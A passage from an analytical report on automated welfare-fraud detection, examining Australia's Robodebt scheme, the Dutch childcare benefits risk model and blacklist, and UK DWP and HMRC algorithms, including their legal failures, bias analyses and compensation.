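The scheme put the burden of proof on recipients, who were less able to meet it because the department had legal power to obtain pay records from employers and they did not. It was still reasonable to ask recipients first, since they knew when they had worked. Officials later defended averaging as a last resort for people who had failed to provide information. But only about 40% of recipients made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have foreseen that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017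 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The penalty had even less support. To impose it, the department had to find that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income, and it seems to have inferred this from the averaged debt itself.

### Why a crude rule matters for automated flags

Robodebt flagged people using an ordinary data match, with no risk score or trained model, and it was reasonable to follow up those flags. The trouble was that the department treated a flag as proof of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. If a good model had chosen the cases, fewer innocent people would have received letters, but the department would still have demanded money from each of them unless they could find their old payslips.

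A learned score might also have been harder to challenge, with no single fact to rebut. Anyone who understood averaging could see Robodebt's mistake, and welfare groups explained it to the minister within three months of the full launch. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports the Commission's warning that "more sophisticated AI and automation" could have "even more disastrous effects".

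Robodebt provides no evidence about how accurate or biased machine-learned risk scores are. It was unlawful because the Australian statute based benefits on actual fortnightly income, so the same calculation might have been lawful in a country that assessed benefits on annual income.

### The promised savings

The government announced the scheme in its May 2015 budget, as the main part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It apparently reasoned that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies must include a lot of overpaid money that it had too few staff to recover. Some people who received letters did owe money, and people with irregular shifts do misreport their income, partly because their pay periods don't line up with Centrelink's fortnights.

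Officials estimated gross savings of A$1.1 billion from the first 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 per review. But staff had already examined the largest discrepancies from those years, and the Commission thought those checks had probably found most of the overpaid money. Many of the remaining discrepancies were like the worked example, where no debt existed. The department overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. The savings also depended on doing without staff, but the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries. Nobody knows how many of the genuine debts cost more to collect than they were worth.

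Ministers also presented the scheme as part of a crackdown on cheats. In December 2016 Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, warned on television that people with debts "may end up in prison", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). Holmes found the evidence showed that fraud in the system was minuscule.

### Four years of legal warnings

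In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed a minute noting that the scheme would need new legislation. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

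By January 2017, newspapers had published many stories about wrong debts, some of which people had first heard about from debt collectors. A young man's suicide had also been reported. The Commission concluded that it was apparent by then that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. The government continued the scheme, and about 930,000 of the 1.15 million reviews took place after that point, according to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's response.

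Outside checks also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked whether the scheme was legal. The Department of Social Services supplied a new in-house legal opinion that allowed averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately captured the legal requirements. Ministers then cited that report as proof the scheme was lawful.

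People could also appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members cancelled debts because an average can't prove what someone earned. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging income in all the others. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore. Citron had warned in 2008 that individual hearings would not repair a fault in the system, and they did not do so here, even though tribunal members had correctly identified the fault.

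In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, advised in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but officials never had the opinion finalised. When a recipient, Masterton, sued in 2019, the government's own lawyers told the department that averaging could not establish her debt. The department recalculated the debt as nil, hoping to end the case before a court could rule. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, also advised that averaged data could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings.

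The second case, *Amato*, ended the practice. The government settled it in November 2019, and the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Shortly before the formal settlement, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based solely on averaged data.

### Refunds and compensation

In 2020 the government agreed to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Larger counts of those affected include people who never paid. The class action covered 648,000 people, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021), and some of their debts were not based on averaging.

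Katherine Prygodicz, whom Centrelink had twice pursued for more than A$14,000, led the class action. The government settled in November 2020, on the day set for trial, and later paid about A$112 million in compensation. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He called the scheme a "shameful chapter" and noted that some people had been driven to take their own lives. He was not convinced, however, that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful.

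The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. In 2024 two recipients sought to reopen the settlement because of this evidence, and the government agreed to pay another A$548.5 million without admitting liability. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) divides this into A$475 million for compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The compensation is more than four times the 2022 payments, which suggests that the missing evidence had made the earlier settlement much smaller.

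Justice Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average is about A$3,800 before the litigation funder's commission. The funder had sought A$71.25 million and has since gone to the appeals court over its payout, as Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. Claimants can choose a fixed payment, which the notice proposed to set between A$350 and A$1,750, or have their losses individually assessed. Assessed claims can include up to A$50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. Close relatives of someone who died can claim for their own psychiatric illness if a debt materially contributed to the death.

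According to *New robodebt class action settlement*, published by Services Australia (formerly the Department of Human Services), the administrators expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying assessed claims in mid-2028, 13 years after the first pilots. A law passed in September 2026 exempts the payments from income tests, although money recipients keep in the bank could still affect their benefits.

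SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the cancelled debts plus the two settlements, so most of it is money the government had no right to demand.

### What has become law

The Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people affected would have a clear route to review, departments would explain in plain language where they used automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated decision systems for fairness and usability. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and promised the framework.

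Three years later, the government has not legislated a framework. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation that closed in January 2025. In July 2026, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint ministerial statement by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, still listed developing the framework as a priority. On 7 September, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require disclosure, a right to fast review and, for high-risk decisions, human oversight with the power to override the system. The bill had not passed by late November, and independents' bills seldom pass.

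Some narrower changes have gone further. A 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in significant automated decisions. The amendment requires this public disclosure but does not entitle individuals to be notified when they are flagged or to have a human review the decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials preparing legislation that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision. This is good advice, but it might not have stopped Robodebt, because the scheme's designers told Cabinet that they needed no legislation.

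Agencies have continued to automate. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes an algorithm that determined older people's care funding for most of a year, during which staff could not override it. After a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed overrides, but only where the result was "clearly incorrect". *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October that some of the most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients would resume the following week. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-riddled IT system. The employment department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training, but welfare advocates objected that the department had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

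### Services Australia's machine-learning trials

Services Australia has also tested trained models. It described the trials at a Senate hearing in February 2025, after the magazine Information Age had reported on them, and published a statement on its use of AI the day after the hearing. Officials said the work was "a long, long way" from regular use, and the chief executive, David Hazlehurst, said there were no current plans to let AI decide entitlements.

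iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases* sets out three trials. One looks for signs that a criminal has taken over a customer's account and is redirecting payments. Another tries to improve the selection of suspicious disaster-relief claims, which staff then either release or check with the claimant. As in California, a wrong flag here could delay money that someone urgently needs.

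The third trial uses a model to search the backlog of possible debts for cases likely to end with no debt, so that staff can close them quickly. In earlier audits, these made up about 7% of debt decisions. Hazlehurst said that a person still makes each decision. This is a much safer use of prediction than Robodebt's, because a correct prediction spares someone a long wait and a wrong one only takes up some of an official's time, provided the official really checks the case. The risk is that staff may start to treat a case the model does not pick out as a sign that the person owes money.

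## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the years up to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often demanding that they repay tens of thousands of euros. Michigan and Australia had relied on fixed rules, often without human review. The Dutch authority used a trained model to choose some of its cases, and officials reviewed the files it selected. Their review did little to protect parents, largely because of the rules they applied.

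The benefit dates from 2005 and covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. The poorest families get up to 96% of the cost and the richest 33.3%. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the final entitlement afterwards, which leaves room for fraud. Other benefits worked the same way. After Dutch media reported in 2013 that gangs had signed up Bulgarians for benefits and kept the money, politicians demanded tougher checks.

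### The risk classification model

The tax authority adopted its risk classification model the same year. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model in detail, drawing heavily on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. The developers compared past applications that the tax authority had classed as correct with others it had classed as incorrect. The model used several dozen risk factors. An application received one or more points for each factor it met, depending on the factor's weight, and the total was its risk score. The model was self-learning, so it could change how it scored people without a programmer rewriting it.

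The tax authority automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to officials for manual review. The officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they could not check whether the reason was sensible and had to look through the file for anything wrong. The authority also suspended payments as soon as the model selected an application, which did some harm before an official had opened the file.

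The model looked for incorrect applications, which are much more common than fraudulent ones. The tax authority said the model was meant to check accuracy, but Amnesty calls it fraud monitoring because the authority, in its policy documents, treated such checks as a way to catch both errors and abuse early. The officials who reviewed the files could label a parent a fraudster however small the error was. A correct prediction that an application contained an error could therefore lead to an accusation of fraud.

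### How nationality entered

One of the risk factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who were not citizens received higher scores. The government told Amnesty that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. That distinction is weak, because although the model did not treat Ghanaians differently from Germans, it gave both higher scores for not being Dutch. The benefit required lawful residence, not citizenship, and the authority could have checked residence status directly.

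The citizenship factor may have improved the model's predictions. People who struggle with Dutch official forms probably make more mistakes on them, and many of those people are not citizens. But a higher rate of honest mistakes is poor evidence of fraud and a reason to offer help with the form.

In findings published in July 2020, the data protection authority called the tax authority's processing of second nationalities "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper" (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The tax authority should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for over 1.4 million people. It had also used nationality to look for organised fraud, which the regulator found unnecessary and prohibited. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the tax authority said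 it had stopped using the data in the model in October 2018 and had finished deleting it by mid-2020. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021.

Nobody has shown how many parents the model selected because of their nationality. Amnesty worked from official reports and parliamentary papers, without the scores or the case files. It established that the model counted foreign nationality against applicants, which is enough to call the design discriminatory, but it did not establish how much difference this made. The government has admitted that the authority was more likely to investigate parents with foreign or dual nationality, but that admission also covers investigations in which the model played no part.

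### Investigations of whole groups

Officials began many of those investigations themselves. After a warning about fraud by 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, at most 2.5% of whom were the subject of the warning. Officials treated a shared nationality, family ties or a common neighbourhood as possible signs of organised fraud, and some called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

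The case that first drew the National Ombudsman's attention was also a group investigation. In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of families who used a childminding agency it suspected. In a 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised the authority's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 of these families.

### Reclaiming the whole benefit

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill and have a signed contract with the provider. If a signature was missing, or a parent paid their share late or paid too little, the authority could reclaim everything it had paid and end the benefit. The table shows how this rule would affect two families with the same childcare bill who each paid €100 too little.

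| | Poorest family | Richest family |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare bill for one year | €12,000 | €12,000 |
| Benefit received | €11,520 | €3,996 |
| Family's own share | €480 | €8,004 |
| Amount paid too little | €100 | €100 |
| Amount reclaimed | €11,520 | €3,996 |

For the same mistake, the poorest family would owe almost three times as much as the richest. If the mistake affected three years of claims, the poorest family would owe €34,560.

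The authority demanded the money immediately, in a single payment. People in debt to it could normally ask to pay in instalments, but it refused this to parents it had marked for "deliberate intent or gross negligence". According to Amnesty, which cites the parliamentary inquiry, the authority applied this label by default, without checking the parent's intent, if a parent it considered a fraudster owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 a year. Officials had chosen the €3,000 limit to process thousands of payment-plan requests faster. Both families in the table would exceed that limit.

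The authority also had to show that its new fraud controls paid for themselves, which gave officials an incentive to reclaim money whether or not the accusation was right.

Parents could appeal to independent judges, but for years the judges upheld the full recoveries. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, read the law as requiring the tax authority to recover the full amount. In October 2019 it reversed itself and held that the same law let the authority reduce the sum in proportion to the fault. Unlike the Australian tribunal members, who could correct only one case at a time, the Dutch court could have ended the practice for everyone much sooner.

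### The fraud blacklist

The tax authority separately kept a list of suspected fraudsters called FSV. The list began in 2014, had a forerunner dating from 2001, and contained about 250,000 people. NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist* reports that an anonymous tip from an angry neighbour or a jealous former partner could be enough to put someone on it. Many employees could consult the list, and people on it could never get off. DutchNews.nl (2022) reports that officials listed people without their knowledge, and that the accountancy firm PwC found some were chosen for their appearance and nationality.

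The tax office stopped using its blacklist of fraud suspects in 2020, after press reports. In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the finance ministry €3.7 million for breaking privacy law in six ways (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022). The fine was equivalent to about €15 per person listed, but the people on the list received none of the money.

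Being on the blacklist also raised a parent's risk score in the childcare model, according to a press article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Nationality could therefore also influence the score indirectly, because when an official listed someone partly for looking foreign, the model counted the listing as a sign of risk. Deleting the citizenship factor would not have removed this effect.

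### The inquiries and the resignation

In 2016 and 2017 four public bodies, including the Court of Audit and the Ombudsman, warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The scandal became widely known in 2018. Parliament appointed a committee to investigate it in July 2020, and that December the committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The report found institutional bias and concluded that authorities had hidden information from parliament or misled it. It also criticised judges.

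Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Rutte also led the next government. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2024 that parliament, the government and the courts had all been blind to people and to the law. The inquiry may not have seen all the evidence, because the finance ministry had not shared a store of sensitive documents with it. In October 2026 the ministry was facing an independent investigation over those documents.

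### Compensation

About 70,000 people have come forward, and the government has recognised 44,000 parents as victims, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Officials finished the main assessments at the end of 2025, almost five years after the resignation. Every recognised parent received at least €30,000, and a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, puts the average at €40,400. About 60% received only the minimum, according to the government's answers to questions from the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

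Those payments come to roughly €1.8 billion. The whole operation has a budget of €11.3 billion, which also covers debt relief, payments to children, further damages and other support. The fines for the nationality data and the blacklist total €6.45 million, less than 0.06% of that budget.

Parents whose losses exceeded their first payment can claim further damages, but these claims are moving slowly. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible, had been one of the officials who warned early about the treatment of parents. In July 2026 she told parliament that over 20,000 parents had applied and that the government expected about 26,000 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). The original procedure would have taken another ten to twenty years, so the government is moving parents to two faster ones. One of them, MijnHerstel, produced about 75 signed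 settlements in its first six months.

The other, run by the SGH foundation, had about 7,250 claims waiting in July. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that SGH was completing around 300 a month in September. At that pace, clearing the July backlog alone would take until mid-2028. Palmen wants at least 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target.

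The government may also have compensated many people it had not wronged. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the mistake had delayed help for real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If NRC is right, nearly half of the recognised victims should not have qualified, and they received at least €600 million.

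The dispute is about parents whose benefits the authority had stopped, saying they never answered its letters. The compensation office recognised some of them as victims because it could not prove that the authority had written to them first. Palmen called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. Postal records can show that a standard letter went out, but not whether the parent replied or how officials treated the reply. This is a fair objection to NRC's figure, but the ministry has no figure of its own. It says it would have to reassess every parent to get one, which it refuses to do. It will not ask for any money back.

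The state's liability may still grow. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one of the mothers and could have foreseen that years of reclaiming the benefit would harm them (van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). The judgment covers a single family, but van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti have already asked the government about it in parliament (2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

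### What the usual safeguards could have prevented

The compensation office uses five criteria to decide whether the authority treated a parent with bias. They are whether officials stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case, demanded too many documents, ran a "zero tolerance" investigation, failed to ask for information they could see was missing, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity. None of these criteria depends on how the authority selected the parent.

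More careful human review would have helped parents who had made no mistake, especially if it had come before the authority suspended their payments. It would have done much less for those with a small fault in their file. Suppose the model selects 1,000 families, of whom 100 committed fraud, 500 made an honest €100 mistake and 400 did nothing wrong. A reviewer who judges every file correctly clears the 400. Under the old rule, that reviewer must still reclaim €11,520 from each low-income family that made a mistake, or €5.76 million from the 500. If the reviewer may reclaim only the €100, the total falls to €50,000. Dutch officials had the files, but to help these families they also needed the authority to make repayments proportionate to the mistake.

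Individual notice might have prevented more of the harm. The authority asked parents for further proof of their entitlement, but consistently refused to explain what was wrong or which document was missing. A parent who learns that the contract lacks a signature can get it signed the same week. Notice would have worked only if officials had then accepted the correction, and it could not have helped parents who really had paid too little. The argument over unanswered letters also suggests that an agency should keep proof of what it sent and received, to protect both itself and claimants.

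A fairness audit would have caught the citizenship factor quickly, since it was visible in the list of inputs. To find subtler bias, auditors would have had to compare how often the model wrongly selected citizens and non-citizens. Later audits of Dutch welfare and student-grant models tried to make such comparisons for various groups. Fixing the bias would have spared some foreign parents an investigation, but if the authority had kept selecting the same number of families, other parents would have been investigated instead and faced the same demands for full repayment. An audit of the model alone would also have missed the investigation of the 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, because officials had chosen them with a database search.

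## Benefit-fraud models in the United Kingdom

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses software to choose which benefit claims to check. It scores housing benefit claims and passes the riskiest to local councils. It uses a trained model to screen requests for advance payments, and simple rules to pick existing claims for review. DWP says a person always makes the final decision. The tax authority, which pays child benefit, stopped payments to thousands of families in 2025 because travel records suggested, wrongly in many cases, that they had left the country.

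The National Audit Office audits government spending for Parliament. Its *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives DWP's estimates of overpayments in 2025-26: £6.8 billion from fraud, £2.0 billion from claimants' mistakes and £1.1 billion from officials' mistakes. DWP counts an overpayment as fraud if it suspects fraudulent intent, which is a much lower standard than proof. Overpayments made up 8.5% of spending on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Claimants also missed out on £3.7 billion through their own mistakes, and officials underpaid them by another £1.2 billion.

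### The housing benefit tool

DWP's housing benefit tool scores people from their personal details. Councils, which pay the benefit on DWP's behalf, then fully review the claims it marks as high risk. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, reports that two out of three claimants flagged in the pilot were receiving the wrong amount. It also reports that over three years of ordinary use, about two-thirds of the flagged claims, roughly 200,000, were legitimate.

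That implies about 300,000 completed reviews, and 67,000 unnecessary ones a year. The group's statement that hundreds of thousands of innocent people face reviews "every year" therefore looks overstated. The Independent's *Council threatens to evict woman after wrongly axing housing benefit* reports that 400,000 of two million claimants were flagged, a figure that may cover a different period or include cases that councils had not finished.

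Big Brother Watch estimates that the unnecessary checks cost £4.4 million, or about £22 each. At that cost, a precision of one in three is good enough for deciding whom to ask for a payslip, although the estimate excludes claimants' time and worry. The Independent reports that a council wrongly ended a 40-year-old mother's housing benefit after a review and then threatened to evict her. The tool only selects claims for review, so the council presumably made that mistake.

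### How the advances model works

New Universal Credit claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment, and can ask for a repayable advance to cover bills. After the Department for Work and Pensions let people apply for advances online, it detected about 100,000 suspected frauds, worth an estimated £98 million to £147 million. It responded by requiring every claimant to attend a meeting before receiving an advance. A machine-learning model, in use since May 2022, and other automated controls later allowed the department to check only some claimants.

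The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes a model that is trained on past claims and scores each new request for its probability of fraud. If the score passes a threshold, the software pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who may ask for more evidence before approving or rejecting it. The caseworker's decision then becomes training data for the model.

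DWP treats every rejection that follows a referral as a confirmed fraud. Some of those rejections may have other causes, such as a claimant not finding a document in time. If so, the model will learn to flag more people who struggle with paperwork, and its measured precision will still look good.

### Three times better than what?

DWP says the model is about three times better at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives the exact figure as 2.9 and explains how DWP calculates it. Staff review a random sample of high-risk requests and a random sample of low-risk ones, combined "in equal proportions". DWP then divides the rejection rate among high-risk requests by the rate in the combined sample.

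Taken literally, this calculation cannot produce 2.9. If caseworkers reject a share *p* of high-risk requests and a share *q* of low-risk ones, the rate in a half-and-half sample is the average of the two, and the ratio is

$$\frac{p}{(p+q)/2} = \frac{2p}{p+q}$$

This can never exceed 2, even if every low-risk request is honest. DWP probably adjusted the sample to reflect how common low-risk requests are. If so, the comparison is with picking requests at random.

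DWP estimated that fraud and error in advances came to between nothing and £60 million in 2024-25, or up to 7.5% of the £0.8 billion paid. If the share of fraudulent requests is about the same as the share of money lost, and the requests the model flags are three times as likely as average to be fraudulent, its precision is at most about 22%, meaning at least 78% of the people it flags are honest. This is only a rough guide, because other controls also stop some fraudulent requests before payment.

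The number of people flagged is also unknown, because DWP has not published it. Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told MPs in a letter that caseworkers had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model in three years, or about 2,300 a year. If the model's precision were 22%, that would mean some 10,500 referrals a year, of which about 8,200 were unnecessary. At 5%, it would mean 46,000 referrals, almost 44,000 of them unnecessary.

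Schofield estimated the direct savings at less than £5 million over the three years. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, notes that the yearly rejections amount to less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances paid in 2024-25. Nobody knows whether the model has paid for itself, because DWP cannot separate the model's cost from other spending on data analysis. Schofield argued that the improved controls as a whole had prevented far more fraud indirectly. That is plausible, since thieves tend to move on when a target gets harder, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed. DWP sent MPs a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026.

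### The fairness analysis

DWP first published its fairness analysis in July 2025, after years of pressure from MPs and campaigners. The analysis covers requests scored from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares each group with the largest group of the same kind on how likely the model was to refer a request and how likely a referral was to end in rejection. DWP treats a referral as correct if the request is rejected. Each comparison is given as a ratio, where 1 means no difference, and DWP calls a difference "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

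The first two columns of figures below are DWP's. The last is an estimate, calculated from them, of how likely each group was to be referred for a check and then approved. It assumes that 20% of referrals in each comparison group end in rejection.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Rejection once referred | Referred, then approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
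| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.1 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.1 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 59 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

The oldest group made up just 0.1% of the requests analysed, because people over 66 can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances. More important, the model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and the share of referrals that were correct was little more than half as high for the older group.

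DWP calls a result good when both measures move in the same direction, so it accepted the results for couples and for people who reported an illness, and said that those for older people and non-UK nationals needed further work. This test is odd because, if the model applied the same standard to everyone, referrals should be right about equally often in every group, although this can fail when one group contains more of the very obvious cases. Judged that way, the result for non-UK nationals is acceptable, but the result for couples is poor, because a referred couple was only a quarter as likely to be rejected as a referred single person.

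Even if the model was equally precise for UK and non-UK nationals, non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to have an advance delayed and then approved, whatever that precision was. They may also find it harder to produce British documents. If so, DWP rejected some of their applications by mistake and counted those rejections as successes.

DWP tested only age among the nine characteristics protected by British equality law. It did not test disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion, sex or sexual orientation. Claimants can answer optional questions about some of these, but DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have answered, and too few of those flagged had done so. It also could not test combinations, such as older women or young migrants. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's evidence to MPs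 that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

DWP is using a model whose effect on ethnic minorities nobody has measured. A low response rate makes that effect hard to measure, but DWP could offer a random sample of flagged claimants a short independent survey, or pay researchers to link the records to other government data under strict controls.

Press accounts differ over which groups the model affected, mainly because they describe different analyses. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* covers an internal analysis from February 2024, obtained by the legal charity Public Law Project under freedom of information law, which found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. An earlier letter from Schofield had said DWP was using three protected characteristics and planned to add more, but the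 2025 analysis covered only one. The 2025 figures on illness do not contradict the 2024 finding on disability, since DWP says that reporting an illness is not the same as being disabled in law.

### What the human reviewer decides

DWP calls human review the "ultimate safeguard". Its caseworkers see the claim and any evidence, but not the risk score, and DWP doesn't tell them that the model made the referral. It also mixes some low-risk requests in with the others. These are sensible precautions against automation bias, because caseworkers can't defer to the model if they don't know it flagged the claim. Later experiments on reviewers measure this bias directly.

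But a caseworker who doesn't know why the model flagged a request can't check whether the reason was sound, a problem Dutch officials also had. The caseworker can't tell the claimant the reason either. DWP's general privacy policy mentions that it may process data with artificial intelligence, but few people applying for an emergency loan will have read it. DWP's entry in the national register of algorithms, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, says that claimants can appeal in the usual way and that there is no separate process for the model. Someone could therefore be flagged because of their age, fail to produce a document and lose the advance without learning that a model was involved.

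DWP could keep the precaution and still give proper notice. After the caseworker has decided, it could inform the claimant by automatic letter that software selected the request, what evidence was missing and how to challenge the result.

The assurance about final decisions also does not cover the pause, which starts before any human has looked at the request. For people whose advance was eventually approved, the median delay was one day, compared with weeks or months for claimants in California. The median does not show how long the slower half of cases took, and people who ask for an advance are often short of money for food or rent. It also leaves out anyone whom a caseworker wrongly rejected. DWP could publish how many people waited more than a week, and how many rejected claimants later got an advance.

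In January 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said it had found no evidence that algorithms in the welfare system had harmed claimants or cost them money, after consulting DWP, software suppliers and a sample of councils. The finding predates both the housing benefit figures and the published fairness analysis, so it is of little use in assessing either.

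The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain, reviewed the advances model more recently. After DWP showed its staff classified information, the IMA said in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was satisfied that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". It took no further action. If that is right, the model differs from the Dutch one, which openly scored citizenship. But other details of a claim can indicate nationality, and the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. The IMA concluded that European citizens faced no greater risk of disadvantage. DWP's published figures cannot confirm this, because they don't separate Europeans from other foreign nationals.

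Caroline Selman, a researcher at the Public Law Project, told Trendall that savings this small raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate, since DWP had justified it partly by the size of the fraud problem. She also argues that people should know when an automated tool played a part in a decision about them, because otherwise they can't exercise their rights. It is hard to judge whether the tool is proportionate without knowing how many honest people it flags.

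### The national register of algorithms

In 2021 the government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies record how and why they use an algorithm, for publication in an online register. Hardly any public bodies used it at first. In February 2024 the government made it mandatory, by policy rather than law, for departments and many other public bodies that deal with the public. Trendall reports that the register had 125 entries by April 2026, all but nine of them published since the start of 2025.

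The entry for the advances model appeared in December 2025. It describes the model's purpose, the human review and the safeguards, but withholds 17 fields on the grounds that disclosure could hinder the prevention of crime. The withheld fields include the model's name, its architecture and how DWP collected and cleaned the training data. The risk of helping fraudsters hardly justifies withholding the field "frequency and scale of usage".

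Selman points out that someone refused the same information under freedom of information law can complain to a regulator, but the register offers no such way to complain. Departments therefore judge their own exemptions. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, DWP also went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

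### Child benefit and the missing return flights

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to families living in Britain and normally stops it when they move abroad. In 2025 it looked for emigrants by matching child benefit claims against Home Office border records. The match flagged parents who seemed to have left the country and not come back. HMRC stopped payments to about 23,500 families, then asked them to prove that they still lived in Britain.

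The border records were incomplete. Some parents had returned by an unrecorded route, such as flying to Dublin and crossing the open land border into Northern Ireland. Others had booked a flight and never boarded it. More than half of the families were still eligible. HMRC could have identified many of them from its own payroll records, because a parent paid every month by a British employer probably still lives in the country, but it had dropped that check to speed up the process.

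After press reports and questions from MPs, HMRC apologised. It restored the payroll check and agreed to write to families and give them a month to reply before stopping payments. Both changes cost little. A family that has emigrated might collect one extra month of benefit, a small loss compared with stopping benefit for thousands of parents who had only been on holiday.

### The 2025 Acts

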